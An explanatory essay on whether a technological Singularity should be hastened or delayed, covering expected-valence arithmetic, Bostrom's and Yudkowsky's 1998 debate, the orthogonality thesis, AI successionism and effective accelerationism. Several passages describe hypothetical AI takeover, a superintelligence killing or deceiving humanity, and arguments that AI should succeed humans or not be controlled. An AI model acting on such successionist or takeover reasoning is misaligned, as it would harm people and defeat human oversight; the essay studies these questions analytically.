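# Judging technological transitions by whether they are likely to be good or bad, and what that implies for hastening or delaying a Singularity

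## What it means to judge a transition by its expected valence

A technological transition is a change in technology large enough to alter how nearly everyone lives. Farming and industry each brought one. Superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more intelligent than any human, could bring a third. This transition is usually called the Singularity, and in it such machines would drive further progress faster than people can follow.

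The possible benefits and harms of a Singularity both look very large. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) lists possible benefits including a cure for every known disease, an end to poverty and great scientific advances. The dangers he lists include the end of the human race and an arms race between warring machines. Should people want a Singularity sooner, later or never?

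Judging the Singularity by its expected valence means estimating how good or bad it is likely to be. The estimate is worth making, but it does not follow that we should hasten the Singularity if it is likely to be good or delay it if it is likely to be bad. Delaying a transition can be worthwhile even when it is good in expectation, and can worsen one that is bad in expectation.

### What counts as a Singularity

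The argument for a Singularity is older than the term. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that outdoes the cleverest people at every kind of intellectual work. Since designing machines is intellectual work, this machine could design a better one, which could then do the same. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

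The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced the word "singularity" in 1983 and popularized it with a 1993 article, "The Coming Technological Singularity". Chalmers notes that the word can loosely mean any ever-faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. In a very strict sense, it means speed and intelligence going to infinity. Suppose machines that design processors take two years to double their own speed. The next doubling takes them one year, the one after that six months, and the whole infinite series fits within four years. The laws of physics would presumably stop the series at some point. Chalmers therefore uses the word for Good's process, in which each generation of machines creates a more intelligent one, whether or not anything goes to infinity. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, he later defined it similarly, as a rapid increase in intelligence to superintelligence.

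Chalmers argues that, "absent defeaters", there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human, soon afterwards AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and soon after that AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create further intelligent systems. It could be a nuclear war, or people preventing the research because they decided a Singularity would be bad. *David Chalmers' "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis"*, an online summary of his paper, quotes his conclusion that the main obstacles are likely to lie in motivation rather than capacity. If he is right, what people conclude about the value of a Singularity will help determine whether and when one comes.

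### Valence, baselines and averages

Valence is how good or bad an outcome is compared with a stated baseline. Most of the literature simply calls a Singularity "positive" or "negative", often without stating the baseline, though the choice of baseline can change the verdict. The baseline might be the world as it is today or the world as it would become without the transition. For a civilisation heading for a devastating war, a transition that prevents the war but leaves everyone a little poorer than they are now would be bad compared with today but very good compared with the war.

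In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) bases much of his case on what happens without superintelligence. He points out that 170,000 people would still die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and humanity would still face existential risk, the risk of extinction or of permanently losing most of the future's potential value. He therefore objects to comparing the development of superintelligence to Russian roulette, where anyone who declines to play is safe. He instead compares humanity's situation to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation.

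Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban on advanced AI, could accept Bostrom's death toll and still disagree with him. They think that building superintelligence with anything like present methods would almost certainly kill everyone, and no patient should accept an operation that almost always kills. They disagree with Bostrom mostly about how likely disaster is and how much waiting could reduce the risk.

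Expected valence combines such probabilities with the values at stake. List the possible outcomes, multiply the valence of each by its probability, and add up the results. If outcome *i* has probability *p*ᵢ and valence *v*ᵢ, then

expected valence = *p*₁*v*₁ + *p*₂*v*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*v*ₙ

Expected valence is a probability-weighted average, so it treats a certain +50 as equal to an even chance of 0 or +100, though many people would prefer the certainty. It also requires probabilities, and some philosophers doubt that anyone has an adequate basis for assigning them when the consequences are this far-reaching.

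The valence of each outcome depends on whose good counts. On a person-affecting view, outcomes are better or worse only through their effects on particular people, here those now alive. On an impersonal view, the good of everyone who might ever exist counts, including people whose existence depends on our choices. Extinction is terrible on the person-affecting view because everyone now living would die early, though they would all have died eventually. The impersonal view also counts the loss of every later generation that would have lived, and so may place extinction enormously further below the baseline. Bostrom therefore finds that individuals' risk of dying stands out from the person-affecting perspective, while existential risk becomes the central concern from the impersonal one.

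### Three judgements behind one word

Someone who calls a Singularity "good" may mean that the world after it would be good, that the world would be better with it than without it, or that making it happen sooner would be good.

It is easy to confuse whether the world is good after a transition with whether the transition made it better than it would otherwise have been. A transition could lead to a splendid world and still have added nothing except its risks, if people would have reached an equally splendid world by slower and safer means. It could also lead to a rather grim world that is still much better than what would otherwise have happened.

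The step to timing is the one that causes the most trouble. Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence at once and never launching it. He supposes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would hold death rates at the level of healthy 20-year-olds, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the chance that the launch kills everyone. Launching then raises life expectancy if

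(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. Taken on its own terms the arithmetic is hard to fault, and it compares only now with never. Suppose the risk today were 90% and ten years of safety work would cut it to 20%. Launching now would still beat never launching, and it would be a dreadful decision all the same, because waiting ten years would beat it easily. Bostrom treats the date as a separate problem, with its own models of how long to wait.

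Good's paper opens with a claim about timing: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Defending the word "early" requires showing both that the machine would be good for humanity and that a later machine would be worse, perhaps because humanity might not last that long without it.

On an impersonal view, the value of a transition can far exceed the value of hastening it. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argues that advanced technology could sustain an immense population living happy lives across the accessible universe, so every year of delay forfeits an enormous amount of good. Yet he concludes that standard utilitarians should maximise the probability that colonisation eventually occurs, rather than try to make it occur sooner. If the good outcome would last very long, a slightly better chance of reaching it can be worth more than an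 extra year of enjoying it.

Some notation keeps the judgements apart. Write *V*(*t*) for the expected valence of a transition that happens at date *t*, with zero set at the world where it never happens. The sign of *V*(*t*) tells us whether the transition at that date is better than none. The value of delaying it by a period *d* is

*V*(*t* + *d*) − *V*(*t*)

and this difference can be positive or negative whatever the sign of *V*(*t*). The notation pretends that a transition has a single date. Bostrom makes the same simplification and acknowledges that superintelligence might instead arrive through many incremental advances and deployments.

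### Two invented examples

The numbers in both examples are invented, and zero represents the value of the world without the transition. In the first example, the transition has positive expected value, and delaying it would allow more safety work.

| Outcome | Valence | Chance without delay | Chance with delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good outcome | +100 | 60% | 61% |
| Extinction | −10 | 30% | 29% |
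| Dystopia | −50 | 10% | 10% |
| **Expected valence** | | **+52** | **+53.1** |

The dystopia ranks below extinction because a future could contain so much suffering that an empty one would be preferable. The risk of suffering on an astronomical scale is known as s-risk. Without delay, the expected value is 60 − 3 − 5 = 52, well above that of never having the transition. The delay moves one percentage point of probability from extinction to the good outcome. Their values differ by 110, so this shift adds 1.1 to the expected value.

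Waiting is therefore right only if it does less than 1.1 worth of harm. That harm would include the deaths that an earlier transition would have prevented and the risk that some other catastrophe strikes first. Since 1.1 is only about 2% of 52, a fairly modest harm would cancel the gain. The +52 doesn't settle whether to hasten or delay the transition, because two people who accept the whole table could still disagree about how much harm a year of waiting does.

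The result depends heavily on the −10 assigned to extinction, so two people who agree on every forecast can still disagree about whether the transition is good at all. A score of −10 means that losing humanity is only a tenth as bad as the good outcome is good, which might suit someone who thinks the lives of people now alive are short and could become vastly longer. If extinction instead scores about −183 and the probabilities stay the same, the expected valence without delay falls to zero, and the percentage point gained by waiting is worth about 2.8 rather than 1.1. Any lower score makes the transition a bad prospect.

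In the second example, the transition looks likely to be bad from the start. It will happen whatever the leading builders do, and they can only decide whether to hold back. If they do, less careful builders will take their place.

| Outcome | Valence | Chance if current builders proceed | Chance if less careful builders take over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good outcome | +100 | 30% | 25% |
| Bad outcome | −60 | 70% | 75% |
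| **Expected valence** | | **−12** | **−20** |

In this example, the careful builders do less harm by going ahead, because the transition cannot be prevented and a delay would change its value from −12 to −20. Everyone should still wish that it would never happen, since that would be worth 0.

That conclusion depends on the assumption that rivals will bring about the transition anyway, which a builder who wants to proceed has a motive to believe. Someone who doubts this forecast has no reason to accept the conclusion. Suppose that holding back had some chance of leading to permanent abandonment, and that less careful builders would take over otherwise. At a 40% chance of abandonment, holding back would be worth 60% of −20, which is −12, the same as proceeding. Above 40%, holding back would be better. A delay that everyone observed and used for safety work could also help, even without abandonment.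 If it raised the chance of the good outcome from 30% to 35%, the expected valence would improve from −12 to −4.

### Why "positive" is too coarse a label

Good outcomes could differ enormously from one another, but both tables put them all in a single row, and asking only whether a Singularity would be "positive" also ignores the differences. The summary of Chalmers's paper lists four possible places for humans in a world after the Singularity: extinction, isolation from the machines, inferiority to them, or integration with them as humans become superintelligent too. People could survive under any of the last three. A future in which humanity is comfortable but permanently sidelined might count as positive and still fall far short of the best one available. Settling for an AI that is merely good could therefore mean giving up a much better future.

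The label can also hide some of the gains from waiting. In the first example, the 60% chance of a good outcome could consist of a 30% chance of +20 and a 30% chance of +180. The average would still be +100, so the expected valence would still be +52. A delay that moved one percentage point from the lesser good outcome to the greater would add 1.6 to the expected valence, more than the 1.1 gained by moving a point from extinction to a good outcome of average value. But the probability of a "positive" Singularity would not change, so someone who tracked only that probability would conclude that the delay had achieved nothing.

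Dividing outcomes into good and bad has some merit. It is easier to think about than a finer scale, since nobody has a reliable way to put numbers on futures this strange. And if the good outcomes are all about equally good, and the bad ones about equally bad, maximising the chance of a good outcome also maximises expected valence. Bostrom's rule in *Astronomical Waste*, to maximise the probability of eventual colonisation, works best under that kind of assumption, and less well if colonised futures vary widely in how good they are.

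### The question in late 2026

The timing of a Singularity has become a practical question because AI systems now do part of the work of building AI systems, which is how Good's process would begin. The research nonprofit METR tracks this trend using time horizons. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, at which the model should succeed half the time. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, put it at around 110 minutes for models such as OpenAI's o3 and found that it was doubling about every seven months. On November 20, 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, with public models reaching up to 27 hours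 on new and harder tasks. These are mostly software tasks with checkable answers, so the figure does not mean that a model can do any job that takes a person 27 hours. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents inside the company completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March, but adds that humans remain central to the work. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a separate METR finding that AI development at Anthropic is going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI, though Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. If the 3.6-month doubling continues, moving AI development a year forward or back changes the time horizon on any given date about tenfold, compared with a little more than threefold at the older seven-month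 rate.

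## The argument for a Singularity whatever its outcome

In December 1998, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that building a superintelligence was the right choice however it turned out. If he was right, nobody would need to estimate whether the outcome was likely to be good or bad. Yudkowsky, who now wants a global ban on advanced AI, was 19 and writing on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped to overcome human biological limits through technology. Nick Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, answered him in a thread titled "Singularity: Individual, Borg, Death?".

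Yudkowsky disowned the argument long ago and later explained in detail where he had gone wrong. Some of its premises still have supporters.

### Yudkowsky's argument

The argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody knows what is objectively right.
2. Either something is objectively right or nothing is. If nothing is, no choice is better than any other, so this possibility cannot count for or against a plan.
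3. If something is objectively right, a superintelligence is the best means of discovering it, and will act on what it discovers.
4. So building a superintelligence is the right thing to do, if anything is.

He used "objectively right" to mean right regardless of anyone's opinion. In a message the following month, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that what to do now was the same kind of question as what the mass of a particle is. He expected the answer to be as strange as quantum physics. He thought human instincts were no guide to it because evolution had produced them for reasons unrelated to what is right.

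He did not claim to know that an objective morality existed. Writing to another member of the list, Yudkowsky (1998) said he could see no good reason why it should exist and merely hoped that it did. The division into two possibilities allowed him to go ahead anyway. Let *q* be the chance that something is objectively right, and in that case let *B* be the value of building a superintelligence and *N* the value of not building one. If nothing is right, he set both values at zero. The advantage of building is then

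*q* × (*B* − *N*) + (1 − *q*) × (0 − 0) = *q* × (*B* − *N*)

As long as *q* is above zero, its size doesn't affect whether the result is positive or negative. Someone who is 99% sure that nothing matters would still have to build the superintelligence if *B* is greater than *N*.

Alejandro Dubrovsky, another member of the list, asked how anyone could know that discovering the meaning of life would be a good thing. Yudkowsky replied that nobody could know whether life was good or bad, but that it was "unqualifiedly good" for a superintelligence to find out and act accordingly. If it concluded that human life was bad and ended it, that would count as a success. On this view, the objection that it might kill everyone failed either way. If killing everyone was right, there was nothing to object to, and if nothing was right, building the machine was no worse than leaving it unbuilt.

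Yudkowsky told Bostrom that he would not grossly violate the ordinary rules of social cooperation to bring about a Singularity. He also said that the ends could not justify the means for any being short of a superintelligence.

### Why he was in a hurry

Yudkowsky also argued against delay on grounds that did not depend on objective morality. As technology improves, he wrote, starting a Singularity or destroying the world takes fewer resources. He thought that a single person with nanotechnology, meaning machinery that builds things molecule by molecule, could do either. Both well-meaning and malicious people would have strong motives to break any agreement to wait. Handing all the dangerous technology to one small, trustworthy group would not work, because developing it would take so many researchers that one of them would cheat. Slowing progress would leave the number of technological risks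 unchanged and give people who could already blow up the world more time to do it.

This argument concerns background hazard, the yearly chance of catastrophe from causes other than the transition. Someone could accept it while rejecting everything Yudkowsky believed about morality. It establishes that waiting carries a risk, which must be weighed against whatever the extra time might achieve. Yudkowsky thought extra time would achieve little, because he expected a superintelligence to do what was right without any safety work. His case for haste therefore depended on his view of morality more than it first appears to.

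### Bostrom's objections

Bostrom (1998) thought that people already knew some of what was right. He pointed out that probably everyone on the list knew it was wrong to torture innocent people for a small amount of fun, and that they could write down many more such truths. Anyone who knows even a few of them has some basis for judging a Singularity. For example, if it is good for people now alive to survive into the world after the Singularity, their chances of surviving affect when it should happen and how hard to push for it.

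Yudkowsky thought it at least 90% likely that torture was "not right", and added that he would cheerfully shoot the torturer, but he would not say he knew it was wrong. A 90% probability is enough for Bostrom's purposes, because if killing everyone is 90% likely to be wrong, there is a strong reason to find out whether a superintelligence would do it. Yudkowsky could avoid that question only by assuming that a superintelligence would never do wrong, so his argument depended almost entirely on the machine's morals.

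He told Bostrom that if it was really right for people to survive, the superintelligences would follow the same reasoning. If morality did not bind them, there would be "a REAL problem", but he saw no way to find out except by trying it. That is a poor test, because a bad result could leave nobody alive to learn from it.

In his answer, which Yudkowsky quoted at length two days later, Bostrom distinguished knowing what is good from wanting to do it. Some very intelligent people are also very wicked. Bostrom was prepared to believe that a sufficiently intelligent being would recognise good and bad, but thought its actions would depend on how altruistic it was. He wanted its builders to give it strong moral drives, including a high regard for human survival.

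Yudkowsky thought this would be a disaster. He warned that a careless definition of "human" might condemn people to live for unimaginable lengths of time, forbidden to upload their minds to computers or even to relieve their boredom. He wanted to program the AI to look for the correct moral answers instead of giving it answers that people had chosen. He was right that slightly mistaken values could produce a future worse than extinction. But an AI that looks for the correct answers and obeys them also has a motive, which somebody would have to build in.

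Bostrom replied that safeguards could reduce the danger of a mistake. For instance, human beings or their descendants might be able to overrule the AI's other rules by a democratic vote. He also used moral uncertainty as an argument against Yudkowsky. The universe has ample resources, so a superintelligence would give up very little by sparing humanity. If human life turned out to have great moral value, allowing a superintelligence to destroy it would be an enormous loss. So even someone who accepts that nobody knows what is right has a good reason to protect people, which Bostrom called a "moral insurance policy".

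The two also disagreed about timing. Bostrom was "pretty sure" that waiting would be right if postponing the Singularity by a year would dramatically increase everyone's chance of surviving it. Yudkowsky said it would depend on how the delay affected the chance of a Singularity. He thought probability mattered far more than time. Fifteen billion years had already gone by, and he did not care about the date as long as it fell within the next thousand years or so. He was in a hurry only because humanity might wipe itself out first.

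Some invented figures show how far apart this left them.

| | Without delay | After one year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that a Singularity happens | 95% | 94% |
| Chance that people survive it, if it happens | 50% | 80% |
| Chance of a Singularity that people survive | 47.5% | 75.2% |

By Yudkowsky's standard, only the top row matters, and there the delay loses one percentage point. Bostrom's concern for survival makes the bottom row matter, and there the delay gains almost 28 points. Yudkowsky's mistake was to maximise the probability of any kind of Singularity, including one that killed everyone. The mistake was not caring too little about the date, since Bostrom also put probability ahead of speed five years later, in *Astronomical Waste*.

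In his message of December 6, Yudkowsky claimed that circumstances could change how harmful a delay was but could never make it beneficial. He asked whether it could ever be better to be stupid than smart when the world was at stake. That comparison fits a person who becomes smarter and keeps the same loyalties much better than it fits a new, more powerful being whose loyalties nobody knows. Bostrom agreed that sooner might be better as a rule of thumb, but thought the builders of a superintelligence should take as many precautions as they had time for.

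### The retraction

Yudkowsky was already having trouble with his position before the exchange ended. On December 7, he recalled predicting that superintelligences would be ethical, and then admitting to himself that he had "no idea" what "ethical" meant. He had really predicted immensely powerful beings with purposes he could not foresee, and assured people that they would approve if they were intelligent enough. He still thought that slowing down would get everyone killed.

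Ten years later, in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky (2008) set out his errors, beginning with the step in which "life has no meaning" cancels out of the calculation. He had imagined utility as a substance that outcomes contain, so a meaningless life contained none and had a utility of zero. But in decision theory only the differences between utilities matter, so adding 100 to every outcome's utility changes no decision. If every outcome were equally meaningful and had a utility of 100, that possibility would cancel too. A possibility cancels when all its outcomes are equally good, and he had given no reason to think that would be true in a world without objective morality.

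In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky traces his first doubt to 2000, when it struck him that people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. He thought in particular of Brian Atkins, who was funding his research institute and would probably rather not die. Yudkowsky's answer was that if nothing was right, respecting people's preferences was not right either. But anyone with such preferences would have a motive to oppose his project and support a rival that respected those preferences. He began to work out what morality to give an AI as a fallback, which forced him to think about the details for the first time.

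Human preferences also change the sum. Suppose that nothing is objectively right, and let *b* and *n* be the values that people themselves would place on building and not building. The advantage of building becomes

*q* × (*B* − *N*) + (1 − *q*) × (*b* − *n*)

Adding the two parts together assumes that both kinds of value fit on one scale, which a philosopher might well dispute. But if they do, the part that Yudkowsky had set to zero could be hugely negative. It covers the case in which his plan was most dangerous, because a superintelligence that found no objective morality would have no moral reason to spare anyone.

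He had also thought of "should" as a force that moves any mind that understands it, so a superintelligence that discovered what is right would inevitably do it. He now saw that he had confused whether a moral claim is right with whether the argument for it would compel every possible mind. Torture can be wrong even if the reasons against it would not move some minds.

Once Yudkowsky had satisfied himself that the meaningless case did not matter, he saw no need to define "intelligence" or "meaning" rigorously. He was good at refuting other people's arguments but did not look for flaws in his own. In a message to another mailing list, he suggested one reason (Yudkowsky, 2004). While he was growing up, his parents and others kept telling him that intelligence had nothing to do with morality. He believed this was false of humans, and defending that belief predisposed him to make the opposite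 mistake about AI.

Yudkowsky also abandoned his case for haste. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes realising in late 2002 that his 1997 proposals would have killed him if they had worked at all. He had argued carefully that full speed was the best available course, but even the best course can be fatal. In the discussion below the essay, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, objected that solving the safety problem would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so anyone who solved it beforehand was unlikely to be first. Yudkowsky replied that other builders were ignoring basic problems that looked to him automatically fatal, and that he could not see what the problem required while he was watching his rivals. This does not resolve Legg's worry, because a careful project that finishes second may still have no influence on the outcome,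 whatever Yudkowsky got wrong about morality. But the retraction does remove the assumption that the winner of the race will have built something good.

### Does intelligence bring morality?

Some philosophers still think that a superintelligence might discover what is right and act on it. Chalmers points out that if Kant was correct that a fully rational being is fully moral, an intelligence explosion could also bring a "morality explosion".

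The most persuasive version of this idea uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose an agonising operation on Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows how much it will hurt, and that Tuesday is just a label on a calendar. Parfit still thought the man was irrational. If Parfit was right, a goal can be flawed in itself, apart from any mistake about how to achieve it, and a superintelligence might see that its own goal was not worth pursuing.

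Defenders can add that a superintelligence would need to understand mathematics, which nobody learns just by looking at the world, and that it might come to understand moral truths in a similar way. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes a related point about the standard example of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Such an AI would have to master human moral philosophy to deceive people, yet never use what it had learned to question its own goal. Aaronson concedes that this is possible but denies that it is obvious.

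The opposing view is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Its supporters can agree that Parfit's man is irrational, but they will point out that his beliefs are true and his preferences consistent, so greater intelligence would have no error of fact or logic to correct. He fails to respond to a reason that other people respond to. The dispute is over whether a superintelligence would respond to it, and calling the machine "fully rational" assumes by definition that it would. Even if the machine saw that its own pain was bad, it might not care about anyone else's.

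Yudkowsky's old argument needs much more than a fair chance that intelligence brings morality. Someone who thinks the odds are even has good reason to lower their estimate of the danger, but must still consider what happens if intelligence doesn't bring morality. Even a perfectly moral machine might conclude that humanity should make way for something better. Predicting that a superintelligence will be moral also means predicting how the transition will turn out.

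### AI as a worthy successor

Other people would welcome AI as humanity's heir. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which AI systems learn from rewards, thinks that AI or AI-augmented humans will inevitably take over. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons: no government or organisation gives humanity a single view of how to run the world; researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works; they will go past the human level to superintelligence; and over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

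Sutton admits the results could be bad, but he encourages people to think positively. He ranks the design of intelligent beings with the formation of stars and the origin of life as one of the great stages of the universe, and says people can choose to see AIs as their offspring and take pride in them. He also thinks humanity has a poor record, and that people should not feel entitled to a good future just because they were here first. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued in an earlier talk that it would be unethical to treat powerful AIs as slaves. The strength of that argument depends on how much the welfare of AI systems counts.

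Patel accepted all four of Sutton's reasons and was still worried. He said that people would be alarmed at handing power to a future generation of Nazis, even though Nazis were human too. Similarly, someone unhappy with the tsar in the 1900s would have wanted to know what kind of change a revolution would bring before supporting it. Patel suggested that people treat AI as good parents treat children, whom they try to make honest and unwilling to do harm without dictating their careers. Sutton asked whether there were any values that everyone could agree on. Patel thought not, but said that people manage to bring up children well without agreeing on true morality. Sutton then suggested that any change should be voluntary. That condition is demanding, because if the most intelligent beings gain power whether or not anyone agrees, most people will have had no choice. Even if succession is inevitable,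 its timing and the quality of the successors could still vary.

Daniel Faggella, who hosts the podcast *The Trajectory*, goes further. According to David Shapiro's *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026), Faggella holds that humanity has a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside. The species would be superior because of its "potentia", which Shapiro takes to mean something like the spark of life. Shapiro no longer believes in succession himself, but he finds the arguments compelling and sees no scientific reason why humans must always be superior to machines.

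The case for an heir has some force. Humans 10,000 years from now may differ from people today as much as an AI would, and if consciousness and good character are what matter, it is hard to see why biology should. Yet a machine can surpass humans in ability without having either consciousness or good character. Faggella's series is called "Worthy Successor", and Faggella describes it as exploring which posthuman intelligences "deserve to steer the future". Some would not, so anyone who takes "worthy" seriously has to judge the outcome before handing over power. Acting on a definition of worth is also risky, because a successor could meet it well and still lack something that nobody thought to include.

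*"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) quotes the journalist Sigal Samuel, who describes "AI successionists" as people who would hand the world to AI even if humanity went extinct. Émile Torres objects that the label hides a wider group, because many people who reject succession by AI still want posthumans to replace the human species, as long as the posthumans are transformed versions of themselves. The two groups could disagree about whether anyone had survived in a future without biological humans.

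### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that began in 2022. Its supporters want technology, especially AI, to advance as fast as possible. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posted as "Beff Jezos", was one of its founders. In the movement's early writings, supporters argued from thermodynamics that matter tends to organise itself into forms that capture and use more energy, that life and civilisation are products of this tendency, and that people should help it along. They professed no special loyalty to biological life.

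A tendency in nature is not by itself a reason to assist it, and energy use is a poor measure of value. Machines could capture the energy output of whole stars in a universe where nobody was happy, or where everyone suffered.

Accelerationists have better arguments than this one. They fear that controls on AI would concentrate power in a few governments and companies, and they expect many competing developers to find and correct mistakes faster than a central authority would. The investor Marc Andreessen adds in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI down will cause deaths that AI could have prevented. These are all predictions about consequences, and they could be wrong. Yudkowsky raised the same point about lives with Bostrom in 1998, when he put the number of deaths at 150,000 a day. That point favours haste only if an earlier Singularity would save at least as many people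 as it killed.

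## Whose good counts, and whether the future is good on balance

Comparing the people an earlier Singularity would save with the people it would kill leaves out everyone not yet alive. Someone who also cares about future generations, conscious machines or animals could accept the same forecast and reach the opposite conclusion.

### Four outcomes under four standards

Suppose that a Singularity could end in any of these ways:

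- Humans flourish. Everyone now alive survives, and their descendants fill the accessible universe with happy lives.
- AI successors flourish. AIs wipe out life on Earth, then fill the universe with just as many conscious minds, which are just as happy.
- The world is empty. All life on Earth dies, and no conscious being takes its place.
- The world is vast and contains much suffering. Everyone now alive survives and does well, and their civilisation fills the universe with minds. Of these, 90% are happy and 10% live in agony.

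Each row of the table applies a different moral standard. The scores and probabilities are invented, and a score of zero represents life on Earth continuing much as it does now, without a transition. The rows use different scales, so +100 in one row is not necessarily as good as +100 in another.

| Standard | Humans flourish (20%) | AI successors flourish (60%) | Empty world (10%) | Vast world with much suffering (10%) | Expected valence |
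| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total impersonal | +100 | +100 | −1 | +80 | **+88** |
| Person-affecting | +100 | −3 | −3 | +100 | **+28** |
| Suffering-focused | +1 | +1 | +1 | −100 | **−9** |
| Survival-weighted | +100 | −50 | −151 | +80 | **−17** |

The total impersonal view adds up all happiness and subtracts all suffering, whoever feels it. Flourishing humans and flourishing AIs both score 100, because eight billion deaths are too few to change the rounded score of a universe full of lives. The world with much suffering scores 90 − 10 = 80, if agony and happiness count equally. The empty world scores −1, because the baseline is a single planet. Extinction is terrible on this view because it is 101 points worse than flourishing.

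On the person-affecting view, it makes no difference who comes after the people now alive. By Bostrom's figures, a successful transition would give them about 1,360 extra years each on average, and extinction would take away 40. If the gain scores +100, the loss scores about −3, but that −3 still represents billions of early deaths. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* argues that even if creating happy people is worth nothing, 7.6 billion premature deaths would be a vast harm, and fairly small reductions in the risk could be well worth their cost. Many people will find the +100 in the last outcome monstrous. They may see no value in creating a happy person but still think it wrong to create one in agony, and so score that world far below zero.

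The suffering-focused row uses the strictest version of the view, in which only suffering counts. Three of the outcomes score +1 because they end the suffering now on Earth, and a paradise rates no better than a lifeless rock. Milder versions give happiness some weight and would rank the paradise higher.

The survival-weighted row takes the total view's scores and subtracts 150 if humanity ends. *Why prevent human extinction?* (Fanciullo) describes recent theories on which humanity has "final" value, meaning that its existence matters for its own sake as well as for the welfare of future people. The penalty of 150 is arbitrary, but any penalty above 100 makes a universe of happy AIs worse than no transition.

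This transition is bad by two of the standards. It is bad by the suffering-focused standard only because of the 10% chance of a world with much suffering, and by the survival-weighted standard only because of the 70% chance that humanity ends. Better forecasting would not make supporters of the two standards agree, because their reasons are unrelated.

### What would be bad about extinction

Almost everyone agrees that it would be terrible if a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with human values, killed everybody, but they disagree about why. Émile Torres distinguishes the process of dying out from the resulting world without people. On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and the lives cut short in the process. On further-loss views, it is also bad that nobody is left. On pro-extinctionist views, a world without people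 would be better than one with them, though most supporters of these views think it would be very wrong to kill anyone to bring it about.

The three views disagree about a peaceful extinction. Suppose a superintelligence persuaded everyone, by honest argument, to stop having children, and humanity died out over 120 years without anyone dying early. An equivalence theorist would have no objection, and a pro-extinctionist would be pleased. A further-loss theorist would call it a catastrophe, perhaps almost as bad as a massacre. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought that a universal refusal to have children would be the worst conceivable crime.

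If the superintelligence used drones and engineered diseases instead, all three would condemn the killing. They would disagree only about what follows the last death. The equivalence theorist would say the damage stops there, although Torres, who leans towards this position, adds that knowing the whole species was dying could make the process worse than any ordinary disaster. The pro-extinctionist would say things then improve, because human misery and the harm people do to other species would be over. The further-loss theorist would say most of the loss was still to come. Derek Parfit argued that the difference between 99% and 100% of people dying is far greater than the difference between peace and 99% dying.

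The size of this further loss depends on the future that extinction would prevent. The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that if humanity lasted another 10 million years on Earth, with a steady population and lives of 100 years, about 500 trillion people would be born. Estimates that include digital minds across the universe reach 10⁵⁸ lives. Other further-loss theorists care less about numbers and point to unfinished projects, such as a complete science, or to the loss of what may be the universe's only moral agents.

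These differences affect how much delay someone should accept. If only the eight billion people now alive count, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million lives in expectation. At Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about that many people die in 15 months. If 10⁵⁸ future lives also count, the same reduction saves about 10⁵⁶ lives in expectation, far more than would be lost during any humanly possible delay.

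Further-loss theorists also disagree about what counts as human extinction. Bostrom has defined humanity as intelligent life that originates on Earth. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" to include descendants with comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. By definitions like these, flourishing AI successors could count as humanity. If they survived, killing every member of *Homo sapiens* would be a gigantic crime but would not cause human extinction. Two people who both want to prevent human extinction may therefore want different futures.

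### Whether AI successors would be a loss

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, bases an argument on the tie in the table's top row. He says people usually argue for delaying AI by starting from Bostrom's argument that lowering existential risk matters far more than reaching a good future sooner, and adding that delay gives people time to make AI safer.

Barnett objects that this reasoning fits an asteroid much better than an AI. An asteroid that ended all complex life would leave nobody to build a civilisation. AIs that killed everyone could still build one, and if their lives were as good as human lives would have been, the universe would lose very little of its potential welfare. A strict utilitarian counts welfare equally whoever has it. Suppose a delay moves ten percentage points of probability from flourishing AIs to flourishing humans. That shift is worth 15 on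 the survival-weighted view, about 10 on the person-affecting view, and nothing on the total view.

He concludes that many people who defend delay on utilitarian grounds are really attached to the human species as a category. He thinks it would be terrible for everyone to die, but he counts that as a harm to people now alive and wants to weigh it against the harm that delay does to the same people, who may die of diseases that AI could have cured. For the longer term, he compares replacement by AI to the way each human generation dies and gives way to another.

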